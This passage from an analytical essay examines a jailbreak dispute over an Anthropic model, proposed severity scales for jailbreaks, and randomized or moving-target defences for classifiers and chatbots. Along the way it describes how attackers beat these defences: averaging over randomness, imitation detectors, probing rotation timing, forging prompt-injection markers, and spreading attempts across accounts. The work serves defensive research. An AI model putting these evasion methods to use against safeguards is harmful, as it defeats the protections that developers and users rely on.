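Much of Anthropic's response in June was predictable. The company had said at launch that people would find jailbreaks and that it had tuned Fable 5's filters to be cautious. An outsider could have guessed that a widely discussed bypass would lead to a retrained classifier that blocked more harmless work.

Moussouris came close to predicting the patch's exact side effect. In mid-June, two weeks before Anthropic announced the patch, she argued that the researchers' requests had worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't remove Fable 5's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. The new classifier later flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging. She had read the report, which most outsiders hadn't, but her reasoning required no knowledge of how the classifier worked, so an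 attacker could have reasoned the same way.

The suspension would have been much harder to predict, because nobody could have inferred all the factors behind it from Anthropic's history of patching. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The outcome also depended on a source that officials trusted, a disagreement over how urgently to act, and an order based on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. Personal relations may have mattered too. Willison quotes an Axios article in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix".

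Now that a suspension has happened once, an attacker can plan for another. A rival company or a hostile government could report a jailbreak, hoping officials would take a competing product offline. Because the attacker would benefit from the reaction, the jailbreak would need to sound alarming and come from someone credible, but it wouldn't need to be useful for crime. This plan would be hard for an anonymous user and easier for a reputable organization.

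Nothing suggests that Amazon had any such aim. It offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so its customers also lost access to Fable 5 during the suspension. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used Amazon's technique in a real attack or reported a jailbreak to provoke another suspension. On 12 June, Anthropic said that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result.

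Criminals did misuse Claude in other ways. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Neither the tool nor this misuse has any known connection with Amazon's technique.

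### Two scales for judging severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed method for measuring a jailbreak. CNAS proposed a method for the US government on 26 June. Anthropic outlined its own four days later and published a fuller draft in early July. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered that draft on 4 July. Anthropic's partners in the project include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

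Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks and runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The CNAS proposal covers any dangerous subject and has no numerical levels.

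| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is the material it obtains? | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, across types of cyberattack | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth, from one exchange to long tasks by an agent |
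| How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's version. If a jailbreak gives attackers no capability beyond what their existing tools provide, it scores CJS-0 and the other criteria don't count. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December of that year would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

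By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would probably have scored at or near zero as well. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute, since officials could have rejected the company's judgement of capability gain. But it would have directed both sides to the testable question of whether other models can do the same thing.

CNAS wants the government to run that test itself. A standing process would reproduce each reported attack, try variants, and run them on models from several companies. This seems safer than letting developers assess their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies dispute the severity of reports and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

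Neither scale accounts for the patch's drawbacks. It could help to judge test results as Oathout and colleagues suggest, scoring the request separately from the model's answer and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. If Anthropic had graded its new classifier this way, users would at least know how much more harmless programming work it blocked.

### What attackers learn from a published scale

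Attackers can use a published severity scale to predict roughly which reports a developer will handle first. Anthropic promises immediate emergency measures only for the most severe class of jailbreaks. An attacker could therefore use several narrow jailbreaks, each with a low score, and hope for a slower response. The draft partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise a score when several findings are more dangerous together.

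A technique reported in confidence would score zero for discoverability, and publicity raises the score, so someone who wanted to provoke a stronger reaction could publish the technique instead. The capability gain rule limits this tactic, because under the basic calculation publicity can't raise a useless jailbreak above CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise a calculated score but not lower it. This stops a company from downplaying a serious finding, which should reassure people like Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It also means that reviewers' discretion can only make a response stronger, so an attacker who wants an overcorrection has some reason to exaggerate.

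The draft's long list of blocked and permitted uses probably helps attackers more directly, since they can use it to guess which kinds of work to imitate. But attackers could learn much of this by testing the public model, and legitimate users need to know what they can expect it to do.

On balance, a published scale seems more useful to defenders. Officials and developers who have agreed on one are less likely to improvise a suspension, and an attacker gains less from an alarming report if everyone expects a measured response. As in the game-theory models of policy commitment, this works only if people believe defenders will follow the rules under pressure. The proposals don't yet contain many rules. CNAS lists possible responses, from a patch to identity checks to withdrawing the model, but doesn't say what severity would justify each one.

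Progress since then has been mostly in measurement. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing what frontier models can do. Because the process is classified, attackers can't study it as easily, but developers also have more trouble predicting what the government will do next.

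In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. Support for this kind of grading has therefore spread beyond Anthropic, whose model the government restricted. The Commerce Department could still issue another directive, but a developer could then cite an industry rating as well as its own assessment.

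## Defences designed to be hard to predict

A published severity scale makes a defender easier to predict. Some defenders make themselves harder to predict by continually changing their defences, so what an attacker has learned may no longer be true. Network engineers call this a moving target defence.

### Moving targets in network security

Most networks stay much the same for months, which gives an attacker time to study them. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes moving target defences by what they change, when they change it and how they choose the next configuration. A defender might change computers' network addresses, their operating systems or the places where it looks for intruders. The choice has to be random, because an attacker who watches a fixed rotation for long enough can learn it.

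The right interval depends on how fast the attacker works. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers rotated operating systems every 60 to 300 seconds. At 60 seconds, the rotation often defeated automated scans of the network. A scan sometimes identified the current system, but that system might be gone by the time the attack arrived. Rotating every 300 seconds worked less well against automated attacks but still worked well against human experts.

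Rotation also fails if one attack works on every configuration. Alternating between Windows and Linux doesn't protect a website from an attack on a program that runs on both. The configurations need different weaknesses, so that an attack that works on one doesn't work on the others.

### Four filters and a persistent thief

Suppose the chatbot in the bicycle-lock case has four filters and picks one at random for each request. One filter misses requests for plays, another misses letters, another poems and another recipes. A thief who asks for a letter succeeds only when the chatbot picks the filter that misses letters, which is 25% of the time. If the thief sends the same request n times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

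The developer could instead pick one filter in secret and keep it. The thief's letter would then work every time or never, so sending it again wouldn't help. But a thief who can also ask for a play, a poem and a recipe could try all four, and at least one would work.

| Tries | Same letter, new filter each time | Same letter, one secret filter | All four styles, one secret filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
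| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 25% | 100% |

Picking a new filter each time therefore helps a thief who has one good trick but hinders a thief who has four. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the advantage of repetition the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023).

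The developer does much better if failed tries have consequences. If it detects every failure and closes the account at once, the thief gets one try per account and needs four accounts on average. If it detects only half of the failures, the thief succeeds with 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%, of accounts and needs 2.5 on average. How much this matters depends on what a new account costs.

None of this helps against a request that gets past all four filters, because it succeeds on the first try and leaves no failed attempt to detect.

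The developer could also run all four filters on every request and block anything that any of them rejects. The thief's letter would then always be blocked, because three of the filters catch it. However, this takes four times the computing power of running one filter chosen at random, and it can block more harmless requests. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, all four together could block up to 0.4%, compared with 0.1% under random choice.

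### Which attacks a moving defence slows

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, argue that changing a defence often helps much less than one would expect. Their main example is address space randomization, which most operating systems use to put a program's parts at random places in memory when it starts. An attack that depends on knowing where something is will then probably fail. A moving target version would reshuffle the memory while the program runs.

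Reshuffling memory locations does nothing against an attack that doesn't depend on them. Against an attacker who guesses, it at most doubles the expected time, because the attacker can no longer rule out places already tried. In the example with four filters, the thief who has all four styles needs an average of 2.5 tries against one secret filter and four if the filter keeps changing. With more filters, the ratio gets closer to two. Doubling the time helps little when guessing is quick. In one test against a web server, the attack found the right location in an average of 216 seconds.

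The benefit can be enormous when the attacker has to learn a secret piece by piece. Suppose that the secret is a key of four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker can tell when each byte is right. Finding the whole key takes at most 1,024 guesses, compared with about four billion if the attacker had to guess all four bytes at once. But if the defender changes the key after every m guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within one set of m guesses. For m up to 256, the chance of doing so is m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24 divided by 256⁴. This gives the following averages:

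| Defender changes the key | Average guesses needed |
| --- | --- |
| Never | About 500 |
| Every 100 guesses | About 110,000 |
| Every 25 guesses | About 8.5 million |
| Every 4 guesses | About 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues consider even a change every 100 guesses ineffective, because an attacker who can send 250,000 guesses will succeed about 90% of the time.

Automated searches for jailbreaks also build on their most promising attempts. A changing defence could disrupt this if a high score against one configuration was a poor guide to the score against the next. But many successful attacks may not depend on the parts of the defence that change. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, prompt injections that read like ordinary office notices got past several different filters.

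### Switching among classifiers

Image recognition was an early testing ground for unpredictable defences in machine learning. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture through changes too small for a person to notice. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) defends against this by choosing one of several neural networks at random for each picture. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game and calculates a mixed strategy, which sets how often to use each network, assuming the attacker knows both the networks and those frequencies.

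On a standard set of handwritten digits, the strongest attack on each of three networks caused it to misread 88% to 98% of the pictures. Choosing among the networks with equal probability reduced this to 76%, and the calculated strategy reduced it to about 70%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, switching among six networks gave 42% correct answers under attack, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

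These are real improvements, but a system that misreads 70% of digits is hardly secure. The attacks transferred too well. The paper measures this with a score called differential immunity. If e is the percentage of pictures on which an attack fools a network, each attack scores

(highest e − lowest e + 1) / (highest e + 1)

where the highest and lowest are taken across the networks, and the whole set of networks gets the score of its worst attack. A score of 1 would mean that every attack failed completely against at least one network. The digit networks scored only 0.29, because an attack designed for one of them fooled it 88% of the time and still fooled each of the others about 64% of the time.

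Switching can also increase errors. When the researchers first trained the digit networks to resist attacks, the best one misread 20% of pictures under the strongest attack on it. Choosing among all three with equal probability raised the error rate to about 24%, because the defender sometimes used a weaker network. The paper's figures imply that using the best network 60% of the time and the second-best 40% would have lowered the rate to about 16%. These percentages are rough because the strongest attack in that test used only 20 pictures.

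In MTDeep, the attacker has a separate attack for each network. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that if a defence switches among only three to six known networks, an attacker might find a single picture that they all misclassify.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, showed that something similar works in practice. They tested MTDeep and three other moving defences on malware detectors. Their attacker didn't know the target was a moving defence. It sent the detector some files, used the answers to train four imitation detectors of different kinds, and kept only disguised malware that fooled at least three of them. Against the weakest defences, this malware evaded detection 96% of the time on Android data and 42% on Windows data, where the attacker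 had fewer ways to disguise a file. The researchers altered lists of each program's features rather than working programs, so real attacks might be harder.

Some of the defences rarely switched models, and MTDeep never did, because its calculation always chose the same one for this task. Another, Morphence, replaced its models after a set number of requests. Rashid and Such estimated that number by sending the same file thousands of times and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows the number can finish an attack before the next replacement.

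StratDef, which switched among different kinds of model, held up better. Fewer than 1% of the disguised files evaded it on the newer Android data. On the Windows data, a file that evaded it once did so again only about half the time on later tries. StratDef did worse when the attacker revised each file after every answer, a kind of attack that defeated most of the defences in the study within 150 tries.

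Rashid and Such also tested a fixed defence that flags a file if any of its models does, like the developer who runs all four filters. It caught all the disguised Windows files that had fooled the imitation detectors, but it raised far more false alarms than most of the other defences.

### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who can't predict a random choice can still prepare for the average one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows how this defeats many classifiers that randomly alter a picture before labelling it. An attacker normally calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the picture to make a mistake more likely. Random alterations make this direction different each time. But if f is the classifier, x the picture and t a random alteration, then

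∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The direction in which to change a picture that works best on average across the defender's random alterations is the average of the best directions for each one. The attacker can therefore try many random alterations, find the best direction for each, and change the picture in the average direction. The finished picture fools the classifier under most alterations, so it matters little which one the defender picks.

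Averaging over a defence's randomness doesn't always defeat it. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it works in easier cases. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that averaging made no difference against a defence that randomly changed each incoming picture. The calculation also requires access to the classifier's inner workings or to a good imitation of the classifier, and someone attacking a company's chatbot usually has neither.

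An attacker without that access can send the same input several times and see whether the answer changes. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who did this and ignored any input that got inconsistent answers. This attacker's effective attack rate was 16.7% higher than that of an attacker who trusted every answer.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether random defences work because they are random. They took three defences for image classifiers and made each one reuse the same random numbers. Two were about as hard to attack as before. The third, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up, labelled 67% of attacked pictures correctly with one fixed noise pattern, down from 88% with random noise. Alternating among only three patterns brought accuracy back to 88%. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of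 these defences, such as the cleaning step, and a little variation supplied the rest.

Some researchers conclude that defenders should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker knows everything about the defence. They also cite evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries, as is usual with a commercial chatbot.

### Switching among chatbots

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) describes a defence that varies which language model answers. The system sends each request to eight models, including two versions of ChatGPT. It scores the answers for quality, subtracts points for toxic language, and picks at random from those above a threshold. The most successful of four jailbreaks got harmful answers from three of the eight models. The combined system gave no harmful answers and never refused to answer.

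The test used only four prompts, and no attacker adapted to the system. The result is also weak evidence that randomness helps, because the system discarded the harmful answers before making its random choice. Always picking the highest-scoring answer might have worked just as well.

*SmoothLLM* makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses to decide whether the request is an attack. This reduced attack success to below 1% on several popular models. It works because many computer-generated jailbreaks fail when a few characters are changed. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences would probably withstand more changes.

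### Randomizing the prompt

Some defences against prompt injection place markers around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a fake closing marker, so the rest of the text seems to come from the developer. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, made this harder by choosing the markers for each request at random from a list of 84.

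In a test of the defence using 1,200 attacks on a program that summarizes text, the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3.

They also calculated the chance of a successful attack if the attacker knows the list. With n pairs of markers, the attacker guesses the right pair 1/n of the time. An attack with the wrong pair still succeeds with some probability p, so the overall chance is 1/n + p(n − 1)/n. With 100 pairs and p at 5%, that is 5.95%. Correct guesses account for one percentage point, and the rest comes from attacks that work without the right markers, which a longer list wouldn't stop. If tries were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in ten tries about 46% of the time.

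The wording of the developer's instruction may matter more than the random choice. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five instructions and 95% with the worst.

The list of markers is public, and a model may repeat a marker in its answer, letting an attacker see and reuse it. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generated new markers for every request. This reduced the success rate of one recent attack from 88% to 38% on Llama 3.3. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance.

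It isn't clear that unpredictability caused the improvement on Llama. The model revealed no markers during those tests, and the attack was a fixed text, so it can't have exploited leaked markers. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, and their form alone may have made them more effective. An attack that asked the model to repeat its markers always succeeded, although no later request would use those markers.

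Neither study tested an attacker who revised the attack after seeing the results, and Wang and colleagues leave this to future work. Attackers who did this beat the secret-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Testing variants before releasing a patch

A developer can also make a predictable patch less useful to attackers by closing the gaps they would expect it to leave. Before releasing the patch, the developer can have a language model write variants of the reported attack and test the patch against all of them.

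Earlier results suggest that testing a patch against variants of the attack before release would catch many narrow patches. Shen and colleagues found that automatically rewording the jailbreaks OpenAI had blocked by November 2023 made them much more successful, and OpenAI could have run much the same test before releasing the patch. Peng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on variants let through far fewer attacks. But neither study compared developers who test variants with developers who don't, so the benefit in practice is uncertain.

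The number of variants tested also matters. If a patch misses 10% of variants, a test of 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that gets past it. If the patch misses only 1%, that chance falls to 18%, but an attacker who tries 300 variants still has a 95% chance of finding one. A small test can therefore catch a bad patch but will often pass one that a persistent attacker can beat. These figures are too optimistic if the developer's variants resemble one another more than they resemble what attackers will write, which may be the case.

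Testing a patch delays its release, but the developer can block the exact technique in the meantime. The test should include harmless requests, since a patch that stops every variant of the technique may do so by blocking everything that resembles it.

### Delaying what the attacker sees

An attacker can use immediate refusals to work out what to change. Suppose that one of 64 phrases in a request triggers the filter. An attacker who tests half of the remaining phrases at a time can find it in six tries, perhaps within minutes. If the developer instead responds only at the end of each week, by closing offending accounts in a batch, the same search takes six weeks. But an attacker with many accounts could run all the tests at once and finish in one week.

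The developer has to let the requests through in the meantime, because otherwise the delay reveals as much as a refusal would. Like rapid response, delay suits only harms that take many conversations. Haghtalab and colleagues' argument for slower learning is theoretical and also depends on the attacker being impatient.

Network security research offers only limited help. In their survey, Sengupta and colleagues found little work on varying the defender's response to an attack. They suggest this is because the defender must first identify attacks very accurately. One established technique is the tarpit, which answers suspicious requests slowly to encourage the attacker to give up.

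A regular delay is itself predictable. Rashid and Such recommend against changing a defence only in response to what users do, since an attacker can control that. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about defences that change after a suspicious event, which a careful attacker may be able to probe without causing such an event. They favour combining these triggers with changes at set times.

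Developers can also give attackers misleading replies. *HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes using a group of AI agents to draw people into a decoy conversation when they attempt a jailbreak over several messages. Honest users whom the system wrongly suspects face the same drawback as with the hidden safeguards in Fable 5. According to the survey, decoys fool attackers for a while, but attackers eventually change their methods.

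### Linking attempts across accounts

Closing accounts works poorly if the thief can spread ten tries over ten accounts. Each account then shows at most one failed request about bicycle locks, which is little reason to close it. If the developer notices that the ten requests are nearly identical, it can count all the failures against one attacker and perhaps block the next account before its request succeeds.

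Rashid and Such recommend adding this kind of detection to moving defences, which otherwise can't detect an attack in progress. They cite earlier work in which patterns across queries sometimes exposed attacks on single-model defences. They didn't test the combination.

After a chatbot jailbreak makes the news, thousands of curious people may send almost the same prompt, and a system that links similar prompts could close the accounts of people who were only trying out what they had read. An attacker could even publish a prompt to hide among those who copy it. Comparing accounts also requires some record of what users wrote, which raises the same privacy problem as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

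### What unpredictability costs

Some of these defences add almost no delay. Wang and colleagues' defence chooses random markers in 0.06 milliseconds per request. Others multiply the computation needed for every answer. One system queries eight chatbots and uses one reply. Evans and colleagues report that, in ordinary software, changing a program's secret keys every tenth of a second slowed it by about 14% on average.

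More movement doesn't always make a moving target defence more effective. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models of such a defence and found that some settings made the protected system less secure.

Unpredictable defences give users less consistent results. StratDef changed its verdict on the same file 5.7% of the time on one set of Android data and 2.7% on the Windows data. A programmer whose request fails in the morning and works in the afternoon can't tell what was wrong with it. They may learn to retry failed requests, which makes an attacker's repeated attempts harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

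Randomness also makes a defence harder to audit, as Lucas and colleagues emphasize. A single test shows whether a particular jailbreak gets past a fixed filter. If a random defence lets the jailbreak through 1% of the time, one test will miss the problem 99% of the time, and an auditor needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking a catalogue of 1,000 known jailbreaks this thoroughly would take 300,000 tests, and the auditor would have to repeat them after each patch.
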